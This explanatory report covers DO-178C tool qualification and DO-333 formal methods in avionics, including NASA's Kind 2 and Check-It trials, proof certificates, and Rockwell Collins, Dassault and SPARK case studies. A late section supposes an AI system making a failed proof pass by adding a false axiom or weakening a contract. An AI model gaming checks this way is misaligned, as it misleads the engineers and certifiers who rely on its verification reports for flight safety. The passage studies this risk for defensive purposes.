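Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and the company relies on the tool's output without verifying it. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, *NASA Formal Methods*, 2017) gives examples of tools that need no qualification. One is a tool used only to find defects, not as evidence for any objective. Airbus was using Astrée this way in 2018. Another example is a test case generator, if engineers review every case it produces.

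Qualification applies to one use of a tool on one project. A company that moves a qualified tool to a new system has to qualify it again, though it can limit the work to the features that the project needs. For example, if a fuel pump's software has no arrays, the company doesn't have to test how the tool handles them.

DO-178C then sorts tools by the damage that an error in the tool could do:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is an example.
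- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the company also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development work.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the company uses its output only for the task that the tool automates.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the strictest.

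| Effect of the tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could insert an error (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Could miss an error, and justifies dropping other work (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could miss an error in its own task only (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

These criteria are specific to airborne software. Other industries may define their own and then apply DO-330's objectives for each level, as AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains.

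### Replacing reviews and replacing tests

Most proof tools fall under criterion 2 or 3 because they check software rather than write it. A model checker that replaces only the review of a design against its high-level requirements falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5, even for Level A software.

A tool that also replaces tests is likely to fall under criterion 2. Wagner and colleagues give the example of an abstract interpretation tool that shows a program never divides by zero. If the company uses this result only to show that the source code is accurate and consistent, criterion 3 applies. If the company also uses it to skip robustness tests of the object code, criterion 2 applies, and a Level A or B project needs TQL-4.

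An unofficial rule of thumb is that a tool probably falls under criterion 2 if it serves objectives from more than one DO-178C table. By this rule, Airbus's unit proof tool would fall under criterion 2, because one proof replaces both a source code review and unit tests, which belong to different tables.

The boundary is open to argument, however, because it depends on what counts as the tool's own task. In *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, Cofer (2015) quoted an explanation that the problem arises when a company claims relief from objectives that "are not the direct purpose" of the verification activity. He wrote "WTF?" on the same slide. Another set of slides, *Tools, Evidence, Arguments and Standards*, gives the example of a formal proof that code conforms to its low-level requirements.

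The answer affects the cost, because TQL-4 has nearly three times as many objectives as TQL-5:

| Subject of the objectives | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the tool | 7 | 6 |
| Planning, developing and verifying the tool | 20 | 0 |
| Configuration management | 5 | 2 |
| Quality assurance | 2 | 2 |
| Liaison with the authority | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 14 |

At TQL-5, a company needs no information about how the supplier built the tool. At TQL-4, it needs the tool's requirements, evidence about its design, and test records. Many formal tools began as university research projects and have no such documents, so Wagner and colleagues warn that TQL-4 may be difficult for them.

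### What the lowest level demands

To qualify a tool at TQL-5, a company first writes Tool Operational Requirements, which describe what the tool must do from the user's point of view. They cover its inputs, outputs and functions, and the computer and supporting software it runs on. The company then installs a particular version of the tool and tests whether it meets the requirements. The company also checks that the requirements are sufficient for the planned use.

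For a model checker, one requirement might be to report correctly whether a counter can exceed a limit. The company could test this with two versions of the pump design, one in which the counter stops at 41 and one in which nothing stops it. The tool has to report that the counter never exceeds 41 in the first version and report a violation in the second.

A tool can pass such tests and still be unsound, because soundness covers every input the tool could receive. Suppose a bug makes the tool simplify x / 2 × 2 to x before it begins a proof. This is correct for even integers but not for odd ones, since 7 / 2 × 2 is 6 in integer arithmetic. If no test contains such an expression, the tests will not reveal the bug. The tool could then report a proof that a program that halves and then doubles a fuel quantity in whole kilograms always returns the original number, even though the result is one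 kilogram too low for every odd reading.

This kind of bug is hard to notice because a wrong "proved" looks the same as a right one. It can also affect many more functions than a single oversight by a reviewer, because an unsound simplification affects every proof that uses it.

DO-330 accepts this limitation because qualification only has to give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces, and human reviewers and testers miss errors too. Cofer points out that DO-333 requires the underlying method to be sound, typically on the evidence of peer-reviewed papers, but adds, "Not soundness of the tool!" The drafting group left the tool to the qualification process to avoid raising the standard. Cofer thought that formal methods researchers imagined a much higher standard than verification tools actually have to meet.

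The comparison with human work is persuasive when a proof tool replaces a review, but weaker when the tool also replaces unit tests, because a unit test runs the compiled function and can reveal an error that the tool missed. Integration tests may still find some of these errors, but they exercise each function less thoroughly.

Souyris and colleagues report that Airbus qualified the formal tools Caveat, aiT and StackAnalyzer under DO-178B. However, the FAA does not let an applicant who upgrades older software to DO-178C simply declare that unmodified tools satisfy DO-330. Tool suppliers now do part of the qualification work. Wagner and colleagues mention qualification kits for Astrée and for MathWorks's Polyspace, and AbsInt provides a safety manual with each of its tools that explains how the company's kits cover the data DO-330 requires.

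Some makers of uncrewed aircraft have complained that tool qualification limits which tools they can use and holds back innovation. FAS's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) responds to this complaint.

### Two trial qualifications

Few formal tools had been qualified when DO-330 appeared. NASA's Langley Research Center, encouraged by the FAA, therefore paid for two studies between 2014 and 2016 to find out whether qualifying such tools was feasible. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the studies as simulated qualifications, so neither was part of an aircraft approval.

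Rockwell Collins led one study with researchers from the University of Iowa. They chose Kind 2, an open-source model checker for programs written in Lustre.

The software in the trial was the mode logic of a flight guidance system, which determines the active guidance modes. One requirement was that exactly one mode be active. The design was a Simulink and Stateflow model, and a Rockwell Collins program translated it into Lustre. Engineers translated the written requirements by hand.

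Kind 2 would replace reviews that check whether the low-level requirements comply with the high-level requirements, are accurate and consistent, and specify accurate algorithms. It would not replace any tests, so the team concluded that it needed qualification at TQL-5.

Wagner and colleagues wrote 111 operational requirements for Kind 2, covering the Lustre features the project used, the rejection of invalid input, and properties the tool had to classify correctly as true or false. Because testing has limited coverage, the team restricted the qualification to a finite part of the language and capped the input length. It also fixed the versions of Kind 2 and of Z3, the separate solver Kind 2 relied on.

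The tests revealed errors in Kind 2. The developers had corrected some and planned to correct the rest, but uncorrected errors would not have ruled out the tool. DO-330 lets a company use a tool with known bugs if it identifies their effects and the limits they place on its use. A company therefore needs access to the supplier's list of bugs, which Wagner and colleagues call absolutely essential.

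Certification experts at Rockwell Collins reviewed the finished package and judged that it met DO-330. The team found no barrier to qualifying Kind 2. This is good evidence that a research tool can be qualified at TQL-5, but the reviewers worked for the company that ran the trial. An applicant would also need evidence about its own configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority.

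The trial also left out the program that translated the design into Lustre. If that program had turned "less than" into "less than or equal to", Kind 2 could have correctly proved a property of the wrong design. A real project would have to qualify the translator too, or check its output.

Kestrel Technology led the other study, with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies. The team simulated the qualification of two tools: Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, an abstract interpretation engine on which developers can build analysis tools. According to NASA, the study's output included reports and sample qualification documents for authorities and applicants.

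Besides the documents for individual tools, Kestrel's study covered theoretical soundness issues that might affect qualification for three categories of formal tools. Bush, Oglesby and colleagues describe this assessment in *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*. They also investigated ways to reduce the risk when a company uses several tools in a chain. Such chains are common, and even the simple Rockwell Collins example needed a translator, a model checker and a solver. An error in any of them could have made the final result wrong.

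### Proof certificates

A model checker gives a counterexample when a property is false, but it usually provides no evidence when it reports that a property is true. To provide that evidence, the model checker can write out a proof, called a proof certificate, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, confirms each step. If a bug in the model checker produces a bad proof, the proof checker rejects it, so the company has to qualify only the proof checker.

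This works because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. A certificate from Kind 2 consists of a whole number k and a statement φ about the program's state. It proves a property P if three conditions hold:

1. φ is true in the first k states of every run.
2. Whenever φ is true in k consecutive states, it is true in the next state.
3. Whenever φ is true, P is true.

Suppose the pump counter c starts at 0. After a low reading, the program adds 1 to c unless c is 41, in which case it leaves c unchanged. After any other reading, the program sets c to 0. Property P is that c never equals 50.

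P is true, but the engineer can't use P as φ with k = 1. A counter of 49 satisfies P, and the next value could be 50. The program never reaches 49, but P alone doesn't rule that out.

A better choice for φ is 0 ≤ c ≤ 41. The counter starts at 0, so the first condition holds. The next value after any value in this range is also in the range, so the second condition holds. The range does not contain 50, so the third holds. Kind 2 may need a long search to find this range, but the checker only has to confirm the three conditions.

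A larger k can make up for a weaker φ. For example, k = 9 works with P itself. To reach 50, the counter would have to pass through the eight values from 42 to 49, but it can't arrive at 42 because it stops at 41. So nine consecutive states can't lead to 50. Kind 2 shortens its certificates by lowering k and removing any part of φ that the proof doesn't need.

A solver could check the three conditions, but the company would then have to trust the solver, a large program. The Iowa researchers therefore used a solver called CVC4 that records its reasoning in very small steps. Kind 2 combines these steps into one proof. The final checker, called Check-It, only has to confirm that each step obeys a fixed set of rules.

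The proof must also be about the right program. Kind 2 translates Lustre into formulas, and a mistake in that translation could yield a valid proof about a different program. Mebsout and Tinelli's *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* describes a lightweight check on this step. In the trial, JKind, a model checker that Rockwell Collins had developed independently, translated the same Lustre program. Kind 2 then produced a further certificate that the two translations always behave in the same way. If both translators made the same mistake, the certificate would not reveal it. Wagner and colleagues considered this unlikely because separate teams had written the two tools in different languages.

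### How far the certificate trial got

Rockwell Collins ran a complete simulated qualification of Check-It for the same flight guidance software. DO-330 already has advice on using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one. Among other things, the company must make sure the two tools are unlikely to fail for the same reason and the unqualified tool can't interfere with the qualified one.

The team tested how Check-It responded to missing, malformed and incorrect certificates. It also reviewed the proof rules by hand, because a checker with an unsound rule would accept false proofs.

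| | Qualifying Kind 2 | Qualifying Check-It |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification level | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Operational requirements | 111 | 82 |
| Estimated effort | 100% | About 75% |
| After an update to Kind 2 | Qualify Kind 2 again | Keep Check-It if the proof format is unchanged |

Check-It consisted of 5,300 lines of C++ and 444 lines of proof rules. Despite its small size, it saved only about a quarter of the effort, and the team found the approach harder to explain to certification experts. Wagner and colleagues therefore expected most avionics developers to qualify the model checker directly, and expected certificates to appeal mainly to companies that wanted more assurance or planned to update their tools often.

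This result reflects the requirements of TQL-5 as much as the value of certificates. At that level, a company doesn't have to examine the inside of the model checker, so it gains little from certificates that let it avoid doing so. Certificates would probably save much more at TQL-4, because writing a design description and development tests for 5,300 lines is far easier than for a model checker and its solver. TQL-4 is also the likely level when proofs replace tests in Level A and B software, a case the trial did not cover.

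A company could go further and prove the checker itself correct. The FAA allows applicants to use formal methods to develop tools. For TQL-1 to TQL-4, it expects the qualification plan to state which objectives this affects.

Certificates also have practical limits. In an abstract in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, Tinelli (2015) called full certification of a model checker "not realistic" because of the work needed to make every part of the tool produce proofs and the size of fully detailed certificates. The alternative was a hybrid in which some components produce proofs and developers formally verify others.

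According to Kind 2's current manual (*Proof Certificates*), the tool's proofs have gaps by default, where the checker accepts steps marked "trust" without proof. An option makes these gaps smaller but doesn't remove them all, and the proofs become orders of magnitude larger and take longer to produce and check.

An engineer who automates the check could also miss an absent proof. If Kind 2 produces only the proof of the property and not the proof about the translation, the checker still exits with the success code, but it prints "success" once instead of three times. A company that relied on certificates would have to look for missing proofs and trusted steps, and justify any that remained.

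### When an AI system writes the proof

Using proof to check the output of an untrusted program is an old idea. Denney and Fischer proposed it at NASA for code generators in *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software*. They would produce a safety proof for each generated program instead of qualifying the generator. They would also produce documents explaining the code, and links between the code, the proof and the explanation.

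The same approach suits AI systems, because DO-178C's two conditions don't depend on how a tool works. If a qualified tool completely checks an AI system's output, the company doesn't rely on that output unverified. How well this works depends on what the AI system writes.

**Loop invariants** are the safest case because a bad one wastes time but can't make a sound proof tool accept a faulty function. The tool rejects an invariant that is false or too weak to prove the postcondition. For the earlier array search, suppose an AI system suggests the invariant that no element up to and including position i equals the value. If the first element is the value, this is false at the start, so the proof fails.

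A proof's length and origin no longer prevent people from relying on it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At one line per second, a person would need almost 200 days to read it without a break. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

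The checker must still report everything the proof assumes. Proof systems generally let users add axioms or assumptions without proving them. An AI system trying to make a proof succeed might add a false one, such as the earlier rule that a square root is never larger than the number itself. The company can search for these additions automatically, but a person has to decide whether to accept them.

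The checker cannot check whether a contract matches what the engineer meant, because it has no independent statement of that intent. Suppose a function should stop a pump after 41 low readings but stops it after 40. An AI system reads the code and writes a contract stating that the function returns OFF when the counter reaches 40. The proof succeeds even though the pump stops too early. Airbus had a similar problem when developers wrote the code before the contract.

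An AI system could also make a failed proof succeed by weakening the contract instead of correcting the program. It might leave the warning light out of the postcondition, or add a precondition that the gauge never sends a negative reading.

| What the AI system writes | What a sound checker settles | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Loop invariant | Whether it is true and sufficient | Nothing more, if the tool proves it and does not assume it |
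| Proof | Whether each step follows | Axioms, assumptions and trusted steps |
| Contract | Whether the code satisfies it | Whether it expresses the requirement |

A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easier to check than the formal contracts for avionics software. The hypothesis is a single statement that mathematicians have studied since 1859, so many people can judge whether the formal version is right. An avionics project has thousands of new contracts, and perhaps only a few engineers know what each function should do.

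According to Airbus's figures, engineers wrote loop invariants for 336 functions in its three new products and completed proofs interactively for 75. If an AI system did all of this work, engineers would still have to review more than 3,000 contracts, which would take about 800 hours at 15 minutes each. AI systems could also draft the contracts, and formalising requirements was one of the tasks that took Airbus longer than expected. But the review of the formalisation, which DO-333 requires, would then matter more, because the reviewer might be the first person to compare the contract with the requirement.

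A company might want another AI system to do that review. If nobody verified its conclusions, the system would need qualification. To meet TQL-5, the company could write operational requirements and test the system on contracts with known mistakes. But a language model may respond differently to two sentences with the same meaning, or even to the same sentence given twice, so the tests would give much less confidence about the next contract than they would for a conventional tool.

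### What the authorities have said about AI tools

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA plans to extend the framework to generative AI later.

ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324, an aviation standard on AI that EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE planned to publish at the end of 2026.

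EASA (2026) made the most direct statement in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It wrote that AI-based tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. A company that relies on the output for a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Counting a proof checker as independent verification would be close to DO-178C's existing rule, but EASA did not specify whether it counts. By the logic of DO-330, a qualified checker should be enough for a loop invariant or a proof if someone has examined the assumptions. It would not be enough for a contract, because the checker never compares the contract with the English requirement.

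## What have projects outside Airbus shown, and how widely is the supplement used?

Airbus spent more than twenty years developing unit proof, with its own specialist group and tools that French researchers adapted for it. A company without those advantages might not get the same results. The best-documented work elsewhere comes from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, Dassault Aviation, and users of SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal verification. Their projects found errors and saved some work, but there is little public evidence that formal methods replaced many tests.

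### NASA's flight guidance case studies

In 2014 NASA published a report it had commissioned to show applicants how DO-333 might work in practice. Darren Cofer and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins, its main authors, applied a different family of formal methods to each of three parts of a dual-channel flight guidance system. Such a system compares the aircraft's actual flight path with the one the pilot selected and calculates the pitch and roll commands needed to bring them together.

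They used theorem proving for the synchronisation of the two channels, which must agree on which one is in charge. When the left channel is guiding the aircraft, a pilot can press a switch to hand control to the right one. Because each channel runs on its own clock and messages between them take time, the left channel could give up control too early, briefly leaving neither in charge, or too late, leaving both in charge. A proof can cover every delay up to a stated limit, rather than the single pattern of delays that a test tries.

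The second study used model checking on the mode logic, which decides whether the system should, for example, hold an altitude or climb at a fixed speed. This logic consists mostly of yes-or-no conditions and a limited list of modes, so a model checker can explore all the combinations. The third used abstract interpretation on the source code of the control laws, which calculate the commands. Arithmetic errors such as overflow are a greater danger in this numerical code than in the mode logic.

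Under the rules of DO-333, the three kinds of evidence can support different objectives:

| Part of the system | Method | What the evidence can support | What tests still have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel synchronisation | Theorem proving | Compliance of the design with its requirements | Real messages arrive within the assumed delays |
| Mode logic | Model checking | Compliance, accuracy and consistency of the requirements | The compiled logic selects the right modes on the real computer |
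| Control-law code | Abstract interpretation | Accuracy and consistency of the source code | The program calculates the right commands |

The work in the last row leaves the most to tests, because a program can be free of overflow and division by zero and still fail to guide an aircraft, for example by always commanding zero pitch.

NASA says the studies focus on evidence that a team could use for the verification objectives in Section 6 of DO-178C. The studies were demonstrations, not certifications, so they don't show that an authority would grant credit for this evidence or that preparing it would cost less than testing. They are more useful as models for an applicant's documents.

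### What model checking found in real products

Rockwell Collins had already used similar methods on products it sold. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes the mode logic of the FCS 5000, a family of flight control systems for business and regional jets. The logic had 36 modes and 488 transitions. Formal verification of an early version found 26 errors, 17 of them with the model checker.

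The product's engineers then judged whether tests and inspections would have found the same 17 errors. They thought conventional methods could have missed 13 and would probably have missed one more. Their judgment is useful evidence because they knew the product, but it is weaker than a trial in which one team tests the software and another checks it formally. The software was also an early version, so the count doesn't show how many errors would have reached an aircraft.

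The model checker NuSMV helped to uncover 98 errors in the company's cockpit window manager. Engineers divided the window manager into five components that they could analyse separately, the largest of which could reach 1.5 × 10³⁷ states. A program that visited a billion states every second would need almost 500 billion billion years to visit them all. NuSMV instead uses formulas that each describe a large set of states, and processes the whole set at once. This works well for logic built from yes-or-no values and short lists of options, like the window manager's, but less well for calculations with ordinary numbers.

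The window manager project also showed that product developers could do the model checking. At first, someone had to intervene by hand each time the team translated its Simulink design for the model checker. Once the translation was automatic and took only minutes, the developers wrote their own properties and investigated the counterexamples. By the end of the project, they were checking the properties after every design change. Airbus also found that ordinary developers can use formal tools if specialists prepare the tools well.

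Miller concluded that almost every system Rockwell Collins had examined had large portions suitable for model checking. The company chose those systems and built the translation tools, so its experience may not be typical. Its results are strong evidence that formal methods find errors early, which is worthwhile even without certification credit. But they don't show that a company can test less, since the source code generated for the window manager still went through conventional tests.

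An academic project later covered more of the development process. In *Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333*, researchers at East China Normal University applied several tools to air data software with twelve modules. They formalised the requirements in the Event-B notation, proved the C code against contracts with the VCC tool, and searched for run-time errors with PolySpace. They identified 16 errors, but this total combines the results of formal verification and review, so it doesn't show how many the proofs alone would have found.

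### Dassault Aviation's robustness proofs

Dassault Aviation has experimented with formal verification since 2004 on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. Engineers design the software as a graphical model, from which a tool generates the C code. The units they analyse average about 50,000 lines, far larger than the single functions in Airbus's unit proofs.

The model has a few hundred assertions, which must hold even when the inputs are abnormal. Most of them limit the values that library functions receive. For example, an arcsine function needs an argument between −1 and 1.

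Dassault's integration tests put a pilot or the real hardware in the loop and check how the aircraft responds to the control laws. They are a poor way to check assertions deep inside the program, because an engineer would have to find a combination of external inputs that breaks a particular assertion, and failing to find one would prove little. Dassault therefore had control engineers justify the assertions by hand, helped by design rules that keep the ranges of values easy to follow.

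In the experiments, two analysers on the Frama-C platform prove the assertions. The first calculates ranges, taking rounding into account, and proves about 85% of the assertions. The second, WP, proves the rest.

An invented example shows why ranges alone may not be enough. Suppose a program calculates this value and passes it to the arcsine function:

r = x / √(x² + y²)

If x lies between −10 and 10 and y between 1 and 10, the square root lies between 1 and about 14.1. An analyser that keeps only these ranges has to allow for x = 10 and a square root of 1, so it calculates that r lies between −10 and 10. But these two values can't occur together, because the square root is always larger than x. A deductive proof can use this relationship to show that r stays between −1 and 1.

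According to Moy and Ledinot, a static analysis expert and an expert on the model need about one person-month to prepare the first analysis. The hardest part is finding a few extra assertions about the results of the numerical library functions, without which the ranges become too wide. The engineers who normally verify the model can then rerun the analysis, though they may need the expert again if a later release changes the algorithms substantially.

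The manual method also takes about one person-month, but engineers must repeat it for every release. The formal method therefore saves nothing on the first release and about one person-month on each later one. Over ten releases, the saving would be about nine person-months, minus the time spent on reruns and adapting the analysis to major changes. These estimates come from people who developed and used the method, and Moy and Ledinot don't compare them with the total verification effort.

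### How Dassault met the coverage requirements

Dassault's answers to the DO-333 activities that replace structural coverage differed from Airbus's because it generates its code from a model.

To cover each requirement, engineers give the analyser input ranges wide enough to include the abnormal values. For instance, if an airspeed signal normally lies between 0 and 400 knots, they might use every value the sensor can send. The analysis then needs no assumptions except those about how the hardware handles numbers.

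Colleagues review the set of assertions by hand to check that it is complete. This is easier than reviewing Airbus's contracts because about 90% of the assertions are simple range limits. A reviewer can easily see that an arcsine function needs a limit on its argument, but it's harder to notice a missing assertion.

For data flow, an engineer specifies in the model which data each part may use. The company relies on the code generator's qualification to ensure that the C code adds no other connections. Airbus can't use this argument for handwritten functions.

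Moy and Ledinot list only these three activities for Dassault and don't explain how it would search for extraneous code. This may have mattered little in practice, because Dassault still tested the software's normal behaviour. It could presumably measure structural coverage in the usual way and investigate any code that the tests never reached. A company that wanted to replace those tests too would need another way to carry out the fourth activity, the search for extraneous code.

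The proofs supplemented a manual analysis and did not replace any tests, so the person-months Dassault saved don't measure how much a company would save by replacing tests with proofs.

### SPARK

Engineers were using SPARK for aircraft software before DO-333 was published. Lockheed Martin first used it in 1997 for the control software of the C-130J, a military transport that the US forces and the Royal Air Force fly. According to Moy, BAE Systems has since used SPARK to prove critical properties of that software during maintenance. This shows engineers can keep using proofs on a program long after its first release. However, Moy gives no figures for errors or costs and doesn't mention any tests that the proofs replaced.

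Ada prevents some errors before anyone attempts a proof. In an earlier example, the pump function passed a quantity in kilograms to a function that expected pounds, and both unit proofs succeeded. In Ada, a programmer can declare kilograms and pounds as separate types, and the compiler will then reject the call. AdaCore gives a similar example with miles and kilometres. If the programmer uses ordinary numbers for both units, the compiler can't detect the error.

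A low-level requirement should state what the code has to achieve, but AdaCore warns that requirements written as code or pseudo-code tend to repeat how the code does it. The company makes an exception for Ada because the language separates a unit's specification from its body. An engineer can write the specification, including the contract, during design and leave the body to the programmer, although Ada doesn't require that order.

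AdaCore has set out which objectives SPARK can help meet. It argues that when contracts serve as the low-level requirements, the notation itself makes those requirements accurate, consistent, verifiable and conformant to a standard. AdaCore considers them consistent because contracts on different functions can't conflict. This is true in the narrow sense that each contract describes its own function, but two contracts can still be wrong together. For example, one function might report a broken gauge as −1 while another treats −1 as an empty tank. A check of the design against the high-level requirements has to find that mistake.

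#### A different approach to the compiler

SPARK users also have to show that what they proved about the source code holds for the compiled program. Moy wrote in 2017 that there seemed to be no reasonable way to show that a compiler preserves the meaning of programs in all cases. CompCert's theorem comes close to this for C, but CompCert doesn't compile Ada.

AdaCore's process instead uses the integration tests that the project needs anyway. Ada contracts can run as part of the program, so engineers run these tests with the contracts switched on. Suppose SPARK has proved that the pump function returns OFF when the counter reaches 41, but a compiler bug makes the compiled function return ON. When an integration test reaches that case, the contract fails, and the engineers know that either the compiler or an assumption behind the proof is wrong.

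Contracts add instructions to the program, and these might change how the compiler translates the rest. The engineers therefore rerun the same tests without the contracts and compare the outputs. If the outputs match, the version that will fly, which has no contracts, probably behaves like the one they checked.

Moy argues that a compiler error would very probably cause a contract to fail during these tests. This is reasonable for an error that affects many inputs, but the tests could miss one that affects few, because the proof covers every permitted input and the tests cover only a few. If the code and the contract contain the same expression, the compiler might also translate both wrongly in the same way, and the check would pass. The process takes much less work than proving a compiler correct, but gives a weaker guarantee.

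AdaCore's booklet lists a SPARK project that claims credit for reduced testing as one of several "possible scenarios", but doesn't name a customer that has done this.

### Has any project acknowledged using DO-333?

In February 2017, five years after the supplement's adoption, Moy wrote that "no avionics-certification project has yet acknowledged using this new supplement". Moy manages the SPARK product at AdaCore, which would benefit from having a customer to cite, so the statement is more convincing than it would be from a critic of formal methods. Some projects may still have used the supplement without announcing it.

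The A380 proofs don't contradict Moy, because Airbus did that work before the supplement existed.

By January 2020, an authority had accepted the plans for Airbus's three new products, though Airbus's presentation didn't name the products. The clearest named example is ATR's new Multi-Function Computer. CompCert's qualification for that computer, announced in March 2026, relied partly on DO-333.

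Both examples have close links with Airbus, which guided the compiler's qualification and owns ATR jointly with the Italian company Leonardo. They show that the supplement now supports real certification work, but not that it has spread to companies without Airbus's experience.

The number of projects that have used DO-333 is unknown, because there appears to be no public register of which supplements applicants have used. Even an accurate count could be misleading, since one project might use DO-333 for a single stack calculation and another for thousands of unit proofs.

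### Are companies using it quietly?

Confidentiality may be one reason companies have published little about their use of formal methods. Miller, writing before the supplement came into force, observed that companies building safety-critical or security-critical systems routinely used their own formal tools without publishing much about them. Unlike researchers, manufacturers don't need to publicise their successes. Some successful methods also acquired new names, such as model-based development, so people stopped counting them as formal methods.

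This is good evidence that formal methods are more common than published projects suggest, but weaker evidence of how widely DO-333 is used. A team that searches a Simulink model for errors and then tests the software conventionally doesn't need certification credit for the search. Rockwell Collins benefited from formal methods this way for years. If many companies do the same, formal methods could be widespread in avionics even though few projects use the supplement.

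### The cost of a first project

The most detailed cost figures come from two Rockwell Collins processors. In 1993 and 1994, the company and the research institute SRI worked to verify part of the AAMP5, an avionics processor. They wanted to prove that its microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out each instruction, matched the programmer's description.

Describing the processor formally took about 2,270 hours, proving eleven instructions correct took about 800, and management and training took 316. Dividing the total by eleven gives 308 hours per instruction. The team found two errors in the microcode just by writing the descriptions, because the formal notation exposed ambiguities in the informal ones. The developers had also planted two subtle errors as a test, and the proofs revealed both.

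The team then repeated the work on a second design, the AAMP-FV:

| | AAMP5 | AAMP-FV |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the design | 209 | 80 |
| Hours to write the formal descriptions | 2,274 | 268 |
| Instructions proved | 11 | 57 |
| Average hours per proved instruction | 308 | 38 |

If both averages count the same kinds of work, the second project took about 2,170 hours in total, roughly a third less than the first, and proved five times as many instructions correct. Miller concluded that a first experiment is a poor guide to the effort later ones will take.

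Miller's own explanation shows that the comparison exaggerates the effect of experience. The AAMP-FV was a simpler processor designed to be verifiable, and Rockwell Collins never manufactured it. Proving more instructions of the same type also lowered the average. But reusing libraries and proof strategies from the first project helped too. The designers had also learned to write the formal descriptions themselves, so no outside expert had to learn the design.

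Dassault's figures support this, since its method paid off only from the second release. A manager who must justify the cost within one project may therefore reject a method that would save money over several. *Practical Uses of Formal Methods in Development of Airborne Software*, an introduction written after DO-333 came out, still refers to the "potential to reduce the cost of verification". It suggests that finding mistakes while engineers are writing the requirements may also save money, because correcting them during system integration costs much more. A company could make that saving without claiming certification credit.

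The first project may also have to pay to qualify its tools. Few formal tools had been qualified before the trials that NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* describes.

### Uncertainty and the coverage rules

Moy blamed the slow uptake mainly on the lack of consensus about how to apply DO-333. The East China Normal University researchers similarly complained in 2020 that the supplement gives no theoretical guidance on choosing methods and tools for each objective. AdaCore was offering a process for SPARK and the researchers a general methodology, so both had reason to emphasise this obstacle. Still, their complaints are consistent with the uncertainty about what evidence of soundness an authority will accept.

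One Rockwell Collins project provides an example of an agreed procedure, though it was a security evaluation by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The AAMP7G processor runs several programs in separate partitions, and engineers proved that the contents of one partition could depend only on partitions permitted to interact with it. NSA evaluators first checked whether the theorem expressed the right property. They then compared the formal model with the microcode line by line, which took the most time. Finally, the certification authorities reran the proof at their own site with a trusted copy of the theorem prover. The processor received its certificate in May 2005.

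An applicant who knows the examination will follow these steps can prepare for each one. Nothing in DO-333 prevents an aviation authority from working in a similar way. But the AAMP7G case concerned one property of one small, critical component, and a line-by-line comparison would be far too slow for an avionics program with millions of lines.

The coverage rules may put off companies that want to start small. If AbsInt's strict reading is right, a company that proved a few functions as an experiment would save almost no testing. Until an authority publishes its own reading, new applicants have to ask it how it interprets the rules before they can estimate the savings. This explanation is plausible, but no company appears to have said publicly that it abandoned a project for this reason.

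### Companies that already have tests

A supplier that has built avionics for decades already has test rigs, test scripts, coverage tools and staff who know how to use them. When it changes an existing product, it can rerun most of its old tests. To use proofs, it would have to formalise requirements that its engineers wrote in prose years ago, and it would save only the work of maintaining and running existing tests. The FAA also lets many companies keep using DO-178B processes that it has previously accepted.

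Existing investment in testing probably matters more for updates to old software than for new products. Airbus designed its new software with proof in mind, and Dassault already had a model and a qualified code generator. Old test scripts are less useful to a company starting a new product, but its test rigs and trained staff still make testing the safer choice for keeping to a schedule. No published account measures how much this investment delays the use of proofs.

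## Which parts of the scheme carry over to AI systems?

Ordinary software around an AI system can meet most of DO-333's conditions for a proof. A small learned component can meet some of them, and a general-purpose language model can meet very few.

The table compares these three cases. The ordinary software includes permission checks, sandboxes that limit which files and network addresses a program can reach, and runtime monitors that check an AI system's output before anything acts on it. The small learned component is a hypothetical neural network that estimates the fuel in a tank from eight probes while the aircraft banks and climbs. The language model is the kind used in chatbots and coding agents.

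| Condition | Ordinary software around an AI system | Small network with bounded inputs | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A requirement that someone can formalise | Yes, for permissions, limits and isolation | Partly: output ranges and stability, but accuracy needs a model of the tank | Only for simple features of the text, such as its format |
| A sound analysis | Yes, with existing tools | Yes, if the network is small enough | None that is practical at this size |
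| A conservative model | Yes: assume the AI system may output anything | Yes for the network, harder for the probes and the fuel | None for the people and events its answers affect |
| Justified assumptions | Mostly checkable | Input ranges checkable in flight, the rest by statistics | Few limits on what users and web pages contain |
| Preservation in the deployed version | Yes, as for avionics | Possible, but rounding and special chips complicate it | Difficult, and the supplier may change the model often |
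| A complete set of requirements | Possible for a small program | No: examples stand in for detailed requirements | No |
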